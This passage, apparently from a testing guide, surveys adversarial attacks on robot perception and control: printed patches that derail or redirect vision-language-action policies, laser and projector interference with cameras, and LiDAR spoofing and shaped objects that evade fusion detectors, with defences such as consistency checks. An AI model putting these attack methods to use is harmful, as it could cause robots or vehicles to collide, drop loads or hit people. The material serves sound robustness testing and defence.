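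On the real robot, a hand approached the target, withdrew and approached again. The robot had to turn away, return and turn away again. It did so in 21 of 25 attempts with the basic pattern and in 23 of 25 when the software also fitted the pattern to the hand. The difference could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't run this test without a pattern.

A printed patch changes the colour image but barely changes the depth image, so a planner that uses both may resist a patch that misleads a colour-only planner. The tester should try each attack with both images and then, if the planner allows it, with each one alone to see which image the planner relies on.

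### Signs of a failed grasp

Measurements at the gripper don't depend on the camera, so they can reveal errors that a corrupted image hides. The table gives rough values for a 1 kg box 6 cm wide.

| Measurement | Good grasp | Sign of failure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger opening after closing | 6 cm | 0 cm: nothing between the fingers; 8 cm: tilted box or another object | A different box of the same width |
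| Finger force and opening during the lift | Both steady | Force drops or fingers close further: the box is slipping | The wrong object, held firmly |
| Added weight at the wrist | 9.8 N | Almost none: the box stayed behind; 5 N: the shelf still carries part of it, or it is the wrong box | A different box of the same weight |
| Twist at the wrist | Near zero | 0.3 newton metres: the weight hangs 3 cm to one side | A balanced grip on the wrong box |

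The robot should check the opening before it lifts the box, the weight once the box is clear of the shelf, and all four again before it drives away. It can also scan the label and compare the weight with the stock record to make sure it has the right box. None of these checks prevents the gripper from hitting a hand on the way down, so the robot also needs limits on speed and force during the approach.

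Trying again after a failed grasp helps if the cause was temporary, such as a brief reflection. If each attempt independently succeeds 80% of the time, at least one of two attempts succeeds 96% of the time. A patch causes the same error again, because the false grasp still scores 0.90 in the next image. The software can set the score of the failed spot to zero, so that the true grasp, at 0.82, ranks highest. But if the whole patch scores 0.90, the software has to exclude all of it, or the robot will try a spot a centimetre away. Moving the camera may also help, since some patches work only from certain angles.

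If the box has an adversarial shape, taking another picture makes little difference. Even if attempts were independent, a 13% success rate per attempt would give only a 34% chance of success within three attempts and 50% within five. A firmer grip, a suction cup or a third finger is more likely to work, provided the box can withstand the pressure. After two or three failures, the robot should leave the box for a person, because each further attempt risks dropping it or pushing it off the shelf.

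## Learned robot policies that turn images into movements

A VLA model outputs a small movement, takes new images, and repeats this until the task is done. Researchers call a program that chooses movements this way a policy. A grasp planner scores its possible grasps, so a tester can see which one scored highest and by how much, but a VLA model gives no such scores. An attacker can mislead a policy without making it mislabel any object.

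### From an image to the next movement

Many attacks target OpenVLA, a freely available model that works in four stages. Two image encoders, networks already trained on large photo collections, turn the picture into lists of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these numbers into the form a language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the instruction. The last stage turns the language model's output into seven values: three for how far to move the gripper, three for how far to turn it, and one for opening or closing it.

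OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. If one step can move the gripper up to 2.5 centimetres either way, each bin is about 0.2 millimetres wide. An attack that shifts the choice to a neighbouring bin therefore changes the model's output but barely changes the robot's movement.

Two other models, π0 and its successor π0.5, plan a short sequence of movements at once by a method called flow matching. The model starts from random numbers A(0) and improves them in ten steps:

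A(k+1) = A(k) + v(A(k), o) / 10

Here o stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and v is the direction of improvement that the network calculates at each step. The robot carries out some of the resulting movements and then takes new images.

### Why a small error can grow

Suppose a patch pushes each movement 1 millimetre to the side, and the gripper needs 20 movements to reach a box. After each one, the policy sees a new image and corrects a share c of the sideways error e:

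e(t+1) = (1 − c) × e(t) + 1 mm

If the policy corrects 20% of the error each time, the error levels off at about 5 millimetres, which a gripper may tolerate. If it corrects nothing, the error reaches 20 millimetres. The error is largest when the policy steers further off course, because it learned from demonstrations in which the gripper stayed near the right path and the new view is unfamiliar. If the policy adds 10% to the existing error each time, the error reaches 57 millimetres and may keep growing after the patch has left the picture.

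The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) treats this growth over time as the fundamental difference between attacks on robots and attacks on programs that classify still images. Most of the studies below therefore count completed tasks in closed-loop tests.

### Attacks on the movements themselves

Wang, Han and colleagues designed some of the first patches for VLA models in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), which they presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. They had full knowledge of OpenVLA and designed patches with three aims. The first patch pushes each movement towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. The second turns the gripper away from the correct direction, and the third makes the model repeat a particular wrong value.

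The first aim needs a way round the bins. Wang and colleagues multiply the value of each bin by the probability that the model gives it and add up the results. This average changes smoothly as the patch changes, so they can use its gradient to push it towards the far end. They also introduced a measure of the damage, the normalized action discrepancy:

error in the movement / largest error possible for that movement

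On a scale from 0 to 1, if the right value is 0.3 and the model outputs 0.65, the discrepancy is 0.35/0.7, or 50%.

The patches raised failure rates by up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot. Most later studies use the same simulator, LIBERO, which has four sets of tabletop tasks. Three sets vary one thing each, either the objects' positions, the objects themselves or the goal, and the fourth consists of long, multi-stage tasks.

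These patches depend on one model's outputs, which is a weakness because an attacker rarely knows which model a robot runs. Later researchers therefore looked for something that different models have in common.

### Disturbing the image encoding

One candidate is the image encoding, the lists of numbers that the first stage produces. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the encodings that two VLA models gave to the same pictures. A single linear formula predicted one model's numbers from the other's and explained about 65% of their variation. If that relation holds, a patch that shifts the encoding in the attacker's model by Δ must shift it in the robot's model by at least

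σ × Δ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which the formula stretches any change, and ε is the part that the formula doesn't capture. With σ = 0.5, Δ = 10 and ε = 2, the shift is at least 3. If ε is 5 or more, the formula guarantees nothing, and the unexplained 35% suggests that ε may be substantial.

The patch pushes the encoding as far as possible from its normal value. It also draws the model's attention to itself and away from the objects named in the instruction, and makes its own encoding conflict with the instruction's meaning.

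OpenVLA is easy to attack this way. In LIBERO tests reported in *VLAGuard* (2026), an earlier encoding patch called EDPA made it fail every time. Part of the damage comes from simply having a patch there, as with the patches on car roofs. A patch with a random pattern raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23% to 50%. It raised the rate from 3% to 20% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that calculates movements directly instead of choosing bins.

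Attackers can also mislead a model about the robot's own body. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a simulated attack that adds a second robot arm to the scene. The attack cut OpenVLA's success rate to 1–7% and π0's to 25–61%. The proposed defence compares the images with readings from the robot's joints.

### Disturbing the internal action states

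Patches aimed at movements or encodings harmed π0 much less, which led some researchers to consider flow matching robust. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, instead attacked the ten steps of improvement with a patch designed to make the direction v at the first step as wrong as possible. In LIBERO, the patch made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. A random patch made it fail 3.7%, a patch based on Wang and colleagues' first aim 13%, and a larger EDPA patch 25%.

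Targeting more steps made the patch weaker. When Tae and Lee targeted the first three steps together, the patch caused 78% of the tasks to fail. The change that most disturbs the first step partly reduces the effect on the last steps, so the gradients partly cancel when added. An error at the first step also has nine more steps in which to affect the result.

Under this attack, movements were off by an average of only 8.5% of the largest possible error, compared with 3.6% for the random patch. Average errors alone would therefore show only a modest difference between a patch that does almost nothing and one that stops the robot completely. In five attempts that Tae and Lee examined closely, the attacked robot closed its gripper within the first seven movements, and its closest distance to the object averaged 19 centimetres. Without the patch, it closed the gripper after about 46 movements,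 once it had reached the object.

Strengthening the attack can raise the failure rate just as abruptly. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could depart from plain grey, the patch broke at most 8% of tasks at one limit and 97% at twice that limit, so testing only at the lower limit would have made the robot look safe.

To get these results, the researchers needed full knowledge of the model, and they pasted the patch into the same spot of every wrist-camera image. The patch would measure 2 to 3 centimetres on a real gripper, but they didn't print one. It also transferred poorly between models. A patch designed on π0 caused at most 9% of π0.5's tasks to fail, and one designed on π0.5 caused 25% of π0's to fail.

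### One patch for several policies, with a control

*One Patch, Many Policies*, from November 2026, compares these aims under the same conditions. Its researchers designed every patch on one policy, FastWAM, and tested the patches unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which build on predictions of how a scene will change. The researchers' own patch disturbs the final internal values that FastWAM uses to calculate its movements. They made two versions of it, each using a different measure of the disturbance.

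Each patch was a simulated sheet 25 centimetres square lying under an object that the robot had to move. The table gives the average success rate over 400 attempts in LIBERO.

| Patch | FastWAM | LaWAM | Cosmos Policy | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 99% | 98.5% | 96.25% | 93% |
| Random pattern | 62.25% | 92.25% | 86% | 87.5% | 76.25% |
| Image encoding, attention and meaning (Lu, Yu and colleagues) | 48.75% | 81% | 74.5% | 66.25% | 49% |
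| First step of improvement (Tae and Lee) | 40.75% | 56% | 45% | 55.25% | 34.75% |
| Last internal numbers, version 1 | 35.25% | 41.75% | 41.25% | 49.25% | 24.25% |
| Last internal numbers, version 2 | 32.5% | 36.75% | 38.75% | 50% | 26% |

The random pattern changes how we should read the first two columns. FastWAM dropped 63 percentage points with the best patch and 33 with the random one, so more than half of the damage came from having an unfamiliar sheet on the table. LaWAM dropped 62 points with the best patch but only 7 with the random one, so the patch's design matters far more for LaWAM, even though the attacker never had access to that model.

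In this table, patches transfer better when their target is closer to the movements. That is surprising, because Wang and colleagues' patches target the movements directly, and later researchers found that they transferred badly. One possible reason is that a patch that only has to scramble the last internal numbers doesn't need to cause a particular wrong movement. The comparison may also favour the new patch, because its designers adapted the rival methods to FastWAM themselves.

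The table appears to contradict Tae and Lee, whose patches hardly transferred, but the sheet is about ten times as wide as their gripper patch, appears in two cameras and lies under the object the robot is looking for. Even a random sheet lowers π0's success rate by 17 points, while a random patch on the gripper caused less than 4% of its tasks to fail. Tae and Lee found that doubling the width of their patch made the attack little stronger, but they didn't try a patch nearly as wide as the sheet or move theirs to the object.

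The sheet's position mattered as much as its pattern. At three other places on the table, success rates with the same two designs were 50% to 91%. In six tasks with two objects, the researchers also moved the sheet from under the first object to under the second. The robots then completed only 2% to 3% of 300 attempts per patch, and in about nine out of ten failures they had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can thus choose which object the robot will fail to handle. That test had no random sheet for comparison. The six tasks also came from the set used to design the patches, so the success rate on new tasks would probably be higher.

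All these figures come from simulation. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a printed sheet lying on a shelf under a box. The tester should try a blank sheet first, then a random pattern, and then a designed one.

### A printed patch on a real arm

The best figures for a printed patch come from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, published in June 2026. The attacker sees only the beginning of an attempt, up to 40 images, and must then choose a patch for the rest. The attacker also needs information from inside the model, especially which parts of the image it connects with each word of the instruction. The attacker places the patch where these connections are strongest. The patch's pattern draws them away from the objects named in the instruction and changes the gripper's path.

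In simulation, OpenVLA failed 81% of attempts under the patch attack, which had 30 images to work from. It failed 55% to 59% under Wang and colleagues' three attacks, which were limited to the same images. These rates include attempts that OpenVLA would have failed anyway. *VLAGuard* found a 50% failure rate with a random patch, although its patches differed in size and position. With only 30 images, the older attacks may therefore have done hardly more than any patch would.

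For the physical test, the researchers mounted an 18-centimetre print on a stand facing an overhead camera. OpenVLA controlled the arm, which made 50 attempts under each condition.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

Drops this large can't be chance. But the researchers didn't test a blank or random print on the same stand, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the pattern. This is a serious gap because OpenVLA was sensitive to random patches in simulation. The model also failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the easier task without any attack, so the result is weak evidence of how a policy good enough for daily work would respond.

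Calculating a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, and the attacker still has to print and place it. An attacker would therefore be too late to disrupt a single short task but would have time to attack a robot that repeats the same movement all day.

### Making the robot do something else

Making a robot complete a task of the attacker's choice is harder than making it fail. In earlier attempts, researchers recorded the robot doing the attacker's task, then looked for a perturbation that made the policy produce the same movements from the recorded images. But the attacked robot soon leaves the recorded path, and the recording doesn't show what it should do from there.

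In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) solved this by running the attacked robot and recording the positions it reached. At each position, they gave the same model a clean image and the attacker's instruction, and recorded its answer. They then adjusted the perturbation so that the model would give the same answer when it received the altered image and the user's original instruction. They repeated the cycle, concentrating on the point where the robot had stopped making progress but still checking the earlier movements.

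The improvement was larger for faint changes to the whole image, which require access to the data, than for patches. On new object layouts in LIBERO, average success at the attacker's task rose from 43% to 76% with whole-image changes. With patches, it rose from 46% to 51%, and it fell for two of the five models. Random noise never redirected a robot in these layouts.

In a physical test, the researchers told a small robot arm to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, the arm picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 attempts, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch made by the older method. It picked up the bee all 15 times when there was no patch, so the redirection is real, but the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be chance.

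Such an attack requires full knowledge of the model and about 50 practice runs for each pair of tasks. It can also depend on the exact wording of the instruction. For InstructVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before it moves, paraphrasing the instruction cut the patch's success rate from 54% to 17% on new layouts. A warehouse that always words its instructions the same way therefore makes the attack easier. Paraphrasing barely reduced the success of the faint changes to whole images. On a variant without the written reasoning, the patches succeeded at most 12% of the time.

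### Objects that mislead a moving wrist camera

Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, so the view changes with every movement. This makes a flat adversarial patch less effective, because the patch appears half as wide at 60 degrees from straight on and about a sixth as wide at 80 degrees.

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) covered a whole object with an adversarial pattern instead. They attacked a small network rather than a VLA model. The network had learned to move a gripper to a soup can using a wrist camera. They compared a patterned mustard bottle with a flat patch they had designed the same way. The table shows how often each drew the gripper to itself in simulation.

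| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Patterned object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73% | 78% |
| 30–40° | 46% | 64% |
| 60–70° | 15% | 40% |
| 70–90° | 11% | 34% |

When the camera moves, an attack can fail because it changes what the camera sees next. A pattern designed only to make the movements wrong caused failure in just 15% of attempts. The gripper turned away, so the bottle left the picture and the policy recovered. A pattern designed to pull the gripper towards the bottle kept the bottle in view, and the policy failed in 82% of attempts.

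Fine details also disappear at a distance, so Lee and colleagues first designed the pattern for distant views and then refined it for closer ones. The resulting pattern drew the gripper to the bottle in 80% of attempts, compared with 74% when they mixed all distances from the start and 67% when they reversed the order.

The researchers then tested real patterned cubes and cylinders on a Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 attempts for each object. The objects drew the gripper in 50% to 73% of attempts, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. When other things hid 40% to 70% of the object, the rate was 37% to 43%. The attack also worked on three networks they hadn't used to design it, drawing the gripper 57% to 71% of the time in simulation.

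Each attempt ended when the gripper came within 10 centimetres of an object, so the study doesn't show what would happen during a grasp. Lee and colleagues also report no real-world attempts with plain versions of the cubes and cylinders, which the gripper might sometimes have moved toward anyway. A tester should include plain versions and have the arm approach from several sides, because a flat patch that fails from one side may work from another.

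### Phantom Menace: six kinds of camera interference

*Phantom Menace* tests robot policies against attacks that interfere with the camera without changing the scene. Lu and colleagues recorded the effects of real interference on images, or took them from earlier studies, and simulated each at three strengths. They tested four models in LIBERO, then used the simulation to choose settings for attacks on a real arm. The tests covered six kinds of camera interference and two attacks on the microphone that picked up the robot's spoken instructions.

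The real arm, a Franka Panda, had one camera facing the table and one on its wrist. Lu and colleagues trained the models for it on an hour of pick-and-place demonstrations with a block. In each cell below, the percentage is the average success rate over the four LIBERO sets at the strongest setting, and the second number is how many of ten attempts succeeded on the real arm.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
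|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5 | 97%; 8 | 94%; 10 | 86%; 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0%; 0 | 48%; 0 | 53%; 0 | 61%; 0 |
| Projected light | 39%; 0 | 93%; 1 | 91%; 1 | 84%; 0 |
| Coloured laser stripes | 6%; 0 | 83%; 0 | 76%; 3 | 78%; 0 |
| Colour bands from radio interference | 46%; 0 | 96%; 0 | 93%; 6 | 84%; 0 |
| Pictures cut and joined by radio interference | 2%; 0 | 66%; 0 | 76%; 0 | 76%; 0 |
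| Blur from ultrasound | 0%; 0 | 45%; 0 | 61%; 1 | 68%; 0 |

In simulation, OpenVLA was by far the most fragile model. Even under the weakest blur, its success rates fell to between 2% and 11%, while those of the other three models fell only slightly. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other models' use of several cameras. Success rates fell most on long tasks. Under the strongest blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 91% of the tasks that varied the objects' positions but only 10% of the long ones.

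On the real arm, the interference made the gripper drop objects, hit its surroundings or pick up the wrong thing. Sometimes the arm moved erratically.

### Where the simulation and the real arm disagree

Lu and colleagues write that the physical and simulated conclusions show "strong alignment". They do align in that interference can stop these models in both settings, but the success rates differ widely. Under strong interference, the three newer models averaged 74% in simulation and 7% on the real arm (12 of 180 attempts).

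Projected light gives the sharpest contrast between simulation and the real arm. Under this attack, π0 kept a success rate of 77% to 98% in simulation, depending on the set of tasks, but succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts on the real arm. Bad luck can't explain the difference, because if the true rate were 77%, one success or fewer in ten attempts would happen about once in 70,000 tests.

The simulation may understate the effect of the light. Lu and colleagues added a recorded pattern to the finished picture, which leaves the rest of the scene visible underneath. A real projector also affects the camera's exposure. If the camera darkens the whole picture in response to the glare, the block may no longer be visible.

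The simulated tasks may also have been easier than the real ones to complete with one camera's images corrupted. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast memorised which movements belong to which scene. Their microphone tests support this explanation better for OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 98% of the tasks with varied objects when it received no instruction. π0 completed only 27% of those tasks without an instruction, so it can't have relied on the scene alone. A third possibility is that the real interference reached both cameras or the more important one, but the conference paper doesn't state which camera each attack hit.

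A tester can narrow this down by saving images from the attacked arm, simulating the attack on clean images of the same scene, and comparing the movements the policy proposes for each set. If only the real images produce large errors, the simulation doesn't reproduce the light accurately. If both sets produce similar errors, the cause is the task or the training. Repeating the physical test with the exposure locked would show how much the camera's response contributes.

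Simulated interference did much less damage than real interference, whereas Wang and colleagues' patches and Lee and colleagues' objects did more damage in simulation than on a real robot. A policy that passes a simulated interference test may therefore still fail against a real laser or projector.

### What adversarial training achieved

Lu and colleagues also tried a defence, adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. They altered 30% of the training data with the six kinds of interference at random strengths. OpenVLA gained most. These are its average success rates in LIBERO under medium interference:

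| Interference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser | 53% | 70% |
| Projected light | 42% | 45% |
| Coloured laser stripes | 24% | 68% |
| Colour bands from radio interference | 43% | 62% |
| Pictures cut and joined by radio interference | 4% | 16% |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0% | 44% |

OpenVLA-OFT also improved, for example from 68% to 97% under blur. No model's average success without interference fell by more than about 3 percentage points.

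Training barely helped OpenVLA against projected light, and on the long tasks its success under projection fell from 14% to 12%. For π0, the simulated projection was so mild that there was almost nothing to improve. Under medium projection, it averaged about 91% both before and after training.

The test also exposed the trained models only to the six kinds of interference they had trained on, so it doesn't show how they would cope with other kinds.

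Lu and colleagues evaluated the training only in simulation and at medium strength. On the real arm, π0 without the training failed nine of ten attempts under projected light. Nobody has repeated that test with a trained model, so there is no evidence that the training would help where the danger was greatest.

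## Adding other sensors: what fusion protects and what it does not

Sensor fusion helps because one attack seldom corrupts sensors that work on different physics, and making their errors agree is even harder. For example, a printed patch can change how software labels a box, but it doesn't move the box, so a LiDAR pointed at it still measures the right distance. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption behind most designs, which is that as long as one sensor is unaffected, some way of combining the data will give the right answer, though the software still has to work out which sensor that is.

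### When two sensors disagree

Suppose the camera wrongly reports that a shelf is 5 metres away, and the LiDAR correctly reports 2 metres. The random error of each has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Software usually combines two measurements a and b by weighting each according to its precision:

estimate = (a/σ_a² + b/σ_b²) / (1/σ_a² + 1/σ_b²)

With the two measurements equally precise, the fused estimate is their ordinary average, 3.5 metres, and a robot that relies on it will hit the shelf. The same method gives this estimate a standard deviation of 0.07 metres, so the software treats the wrong answer as more reliable than either measurement.

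A more precise LiDAR helps only if the attack is on the camera. With a LiDAR standard deviation of 0.03 metres, the estimate falls to 2.25 metres when the camera wrongly reports 5 metres, but rises to 4.75 metres when the LiDAR makes that error. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat an attack on one sensor as dangerous only if that sensor's error dominates the fused result.

A consistency test checks whether the gap between two measurements is too large for random error:

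|a − b| / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) = 3 / 0.141 ≈ 21

Random errors exceed 3 standard deviations about once in 370 comparisons and practically never reach 21. The test detects the conflict at once but doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because the result would also be 21 if the LiDAR were wrong and the camera right.

To find the faulty sensor, the robot needs a third source or a model it can trust. If both sensors measured 2.5 metres a moment ago and the wheels have since carried the robot half a metre closer, the shelf should now be 2 metres away, and the camera is wrong. With three independent distance sensors, the software can take the middle value. One false reading can't move that value outside the range of the other two. With only two sensors, a driving robot can act on the shorter distance. That prevents the collision, but it lets an attacker stop the robot with a false obstacle.

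The threshold sets how large an error an attacker can get past the test. At ten comparisons a second, a limit of 3 standard deviations causes a false alarm about every 37 seconds. A limit of 5 makes false alarms very rare but allows gaps of up to 71 centimetres, which can shift the average by up to about 35 centimetres.

Detecting an error that builds up slowly requires a test that adds up the differences between the camera's and the wheels' estimates of movement. Suppose an attack makes the camera overstate the robot's movement by 2 millimetres per picture, and the difference between the two estimates normally has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. No single picture looks suspicious. Over 300 pictures, or ten seconds, the false movement adds up to 600 millimetres, while the standard deviation of the summed random errors, if they are independent, is only about 87. The total is then almost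 7 standard deviations from zero. A constant calibration error would add up in the same way, so the tester has to measure the normal drift first.

### Where a corrupted picture enters

Fusion systems differ in how much they process each sensor's data before combining them. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early from late fusion. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a third type between them, feature-level fusion, which most recent detectors use.

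| Type | What the software combines | What a corrupted picture does |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Measurements, for example by giving each LiDAR point the colour or label of the pixel it falls on | Attaches wrong labels to correct points |
| Feature-level | Lists of numbers that neural networks have calculated from the picture and from the points | Alters the shared calculation, sometimes for objects far from the corrupted area |
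| Late | Finished lists of objects, one from each sensor | Adds or removes objects in the camera's list only |

If a robot using late fusion stops for any object that either sensor detects, an attacker has to hide a real object from both. If an attack hides a box from the camera 80% of the time and the LiDAR independently misses 5% of boxes, the robot misses the box only 4% of the time. But a false object from either sensor is then enough to stop the robot. Requiring both sensors to agree blocks false objects that only one sensor reports, but it lets an attacker hide a real object by fooling just one sensor.

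Early and feature-level fusion have no such rule. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor from ordinary data, so it does not learn what to do when one is attacked.

All three types also depend on correct alignment. If a knock turns the camera by 1 degree, its picture shifts by about 9 centimetres at 5 metres, and LiDAR points from the edge of a box fall on pixels of the wall behind it. Delays cause the same problem. If the robot turns at 90 degrees a second and the pictures arrive 50 milliseconds late, the two sensors' data are misaligned by 4.5 degrees, or 39 centimetres at 5 metres. An attacker who can delay messages therefore doesn't need to falsify them. Li and colleagues list a digital attack from 2025, DejaVu, that exploits such delays against a fusion detector.

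### How much fusion helps against camera attacks

Experiments mostly support fusion when an attack targets only one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2022), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested object-detection networks for self-driving cars. Networks that combined camera and LiDAR were usually more accurate and more resistant to single-sensor attacks than networks with one sensor. Without special training, early fusion was more resistant than late fusion.

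In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-generated pedestrians into recorded street scenes, 5 to 15 metres in front of the car, and simulated both the camera images and the LiDAR points. A camera detector missed ordinary pedestrians in 5% of trials, and a fusion detector missed them in 20%. When the researchers designed pedestrians to mislead only the camera detector, it missed 78% of them, but the fusion detector missed only 23%. LiDAR may not fully explain this difference, because attacks designed on one network often transfer poorly to another anyway.

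An attacker can also design a picture against the fusion network. Cheng and colleagues did this with full knowledge of six fusion detectors, changing the camera images but not the LiDAR data. With a patch on the target object, the detectors' average score for it fell from 0.728 to 0.156. A camera-only detector's score fell from 0.955 to 0.095. Fusion therefore reduced the relative loss only from 90% to 79%. These figures compare a patched object with a bare one, so part of the loss may come from covering the object.

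Patches on the road were meant to hide any nearby object from a stationary car. They cut average precision across all object types from 0.824 to 0.353 for one fusion detector and from 0.886 to 0.553 for another. The other four fusion detectors barely changed, but neither did the camera-only detector, so LiDAR does not explain their resistance. Vulnerability depended on whether the network let one part of the image affect its detections in another.

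Cheng and colleagues also offer a way to find this out before designing any patch. Their program looks for a change to the picture that lowers all detection scores, but adds a penalty for every area it alters:

minimise (detection scores)² + λ × (strength of the change in each area)²

The changes to the image are concentrated where the network is weakest. If they lie mainly on the objects, a tester can focus on patches stuck to boxes, but if they cover the whole image, the tester also needs to test floors and walls.

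For a physical test, the researchers arranged three pedestrians to match recorded LiDAR data, photographed them with and without a printed patch, and replaced the original images in 30 recorded scenes with these photographs. With the patch, the average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR never measured the real patch, but a flat print would hardly have changed its readings.

### One object that misleads both sensors

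A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly its shape, and a laser aimed at a LiDAR doesn't put a convincing object into a camera image. Changing an object's shape affects both sensors, because it moves the points where laser pulses land and alters the shading and outline in the camera image. Cao and colleagues used this to design objects that neither sensor's software would detect.

The researchers started with a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in, and moved points on their surfaces by about 3.4 centimetres on average. They had full knowledge of the detection networks, which came from two freely available self-driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. An attack counted as a success only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered it. In 100 rendered street scenes, the attack succeeded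 every time with the cone and the bench, and 91% to 97% of the time with the toy car, depending on the networks. Random dents of similar size made the cone go undetected in only 8% of scenes, so the attack's success depended on how the shape changes were designed.

| Physical or closed-loop test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cm cube, LiDAR on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 scans | Detected in 1 of 108 |
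| Cone at about one-seventh scale, camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 |
| Simulated car driving towards a cone | No collisions | Collision in all 100 runs |

These results are strong, but the only physical test with both sensors used a miniature road made of printed paper, and the researchers had to scale up the LiDAR points to imitate a full-sized cone.

The LiDAR still measured the altered cone, but the network didn't recognise those points as an obstacle. A rule that stops the robot when anything solid comes within a set distance doesn't depend on recognition, so this kind of object should still trigger it. A warehouse robot can use such a rule more easily than a car, because the robot drives slowly on a flat floor and an unnecessary stop rarely endangers anyone. The tester should make sure that the rule uses the raw distances and that the fusion network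 can't override it.

*Agent-OBJ* shows that an attacker can now design such objects without access to the networks. A language model repeatedly changed the description of a pedestrian, for example by adding a bag, and another program built the figure. The search kept changes that lowered the scores of both the camera detector and the fusion detector. Both detectors missed ordinary figures in 1% of trials and the designed ones in 64%. Both also missed the designed figures in 54% of trials when the camera detector was replaced with a different one, and in 66% when the fusion detector was replaced instead.

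The camera detector missed the pedestrian in 68% of trials and the fusion detector in 96%. Both missed in 64%, so at least one must have missed in every trial. A robot that stops when either detector sees the pedestrian would have stopped in 36% of trials, while one that requires both would never have stopped. The figures used in the attack exist only on a computer, and the program designed a new one for each scene, so the *Agent-OBJ* results are weak evidence about a printed object that a robot passes in many places.

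Two kinds of camera can also fail together. Gupta and Passerone describe a single physical patch, cut to a specially designed shape, that hid a pedestrian from the detectors of both an ordinary camera and an infrared one. An infrared camera forms its picture from different light, but its detector still relies on outlines.

### False distances that agree with the picture

A single camera measures direction much better than distance. With a focal length of 640 pixels, a point 0.5 metres to the right and 4 metres ahead appears 80 pixels from the image centre, and so does a point 0.25 metres to the right and 2 metres ahead. The points that would appear inside a detected object's rectangle form a pyramid with its tip at the camera, called a frustum.

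The frustum attack exploits this. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues placed a few dozen false LiDAR points in line with a real object but at the wrong distance. The camera also detects an object in that direction, so a check that compares only directions finds no conflict. The attack worked against three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models, and required no knowledge of the software. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it also got past three defences built to detect false LiDAR points.

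Checking an object's size can help. If the camera recognises a standard carton 40 centimetres high, and the carton is 64 pixels high in the image, it must be 4 metres away. LiDAR points at 2 metres would imply a carton 20 centimetres high. A stereo camera can measure the distance directly, so in this case it works better with a LiDAR than a single camera does.

The hardware also limits the danger. Zhang and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to create false objects closer than 5 metres against modern LiDAR, and this range matters most in an aisle.

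*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) goes further and gives both sensors the same false object. Khan and Hasan inserted a car or pedestrian into 400 recorded scenes by adding a patch to the image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. But they altered stored data and didn't build the projector and LiDAR transmitter that a real attack would need. They also took the false objects from real recordings, so a detector that works properly ought to report them. Repeating the test with the LiDAR points but without the image patch would show whether the patch contributes anything.

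Coordinated attacks are still a small part of the research. Of the 48 studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, 41 altered a sensor's input and only 6 attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they described.

### Colour with depth

Many robot arms already have an RGB-D camera, which measures depth as well as colour. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) investigated whether colour or depth makes recognition vulnerable. They used RCFusion, a network that processes colour and depth separately and combines the results from several layers. The table shows its accuracy without an attack.

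| Input | Household objects shown singly | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 95% | 92% |
| Colour only | 89% | 87% |
| Depth only | 82% | 40% |

A small designed change to the colour image alone reduced the combined system's accuracy to zero, as quickly as changing both images. A change to the depth image alone had to be considerably larger to have the same effect. When the researchers altered only a patch of the colour image, the combined system was almost as vulnerable as an ordinary colour network. They designed a new patch for each picture and didn't print any, so these tests show close to the worst case.

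To explain the results, they compared the outputs of different layers within each network and found that these were more alike in the depth network. They suspect that the depth network has learned a simpler function, which small changes to the image disturb less. This explanation fits the results, but they don't prove it.

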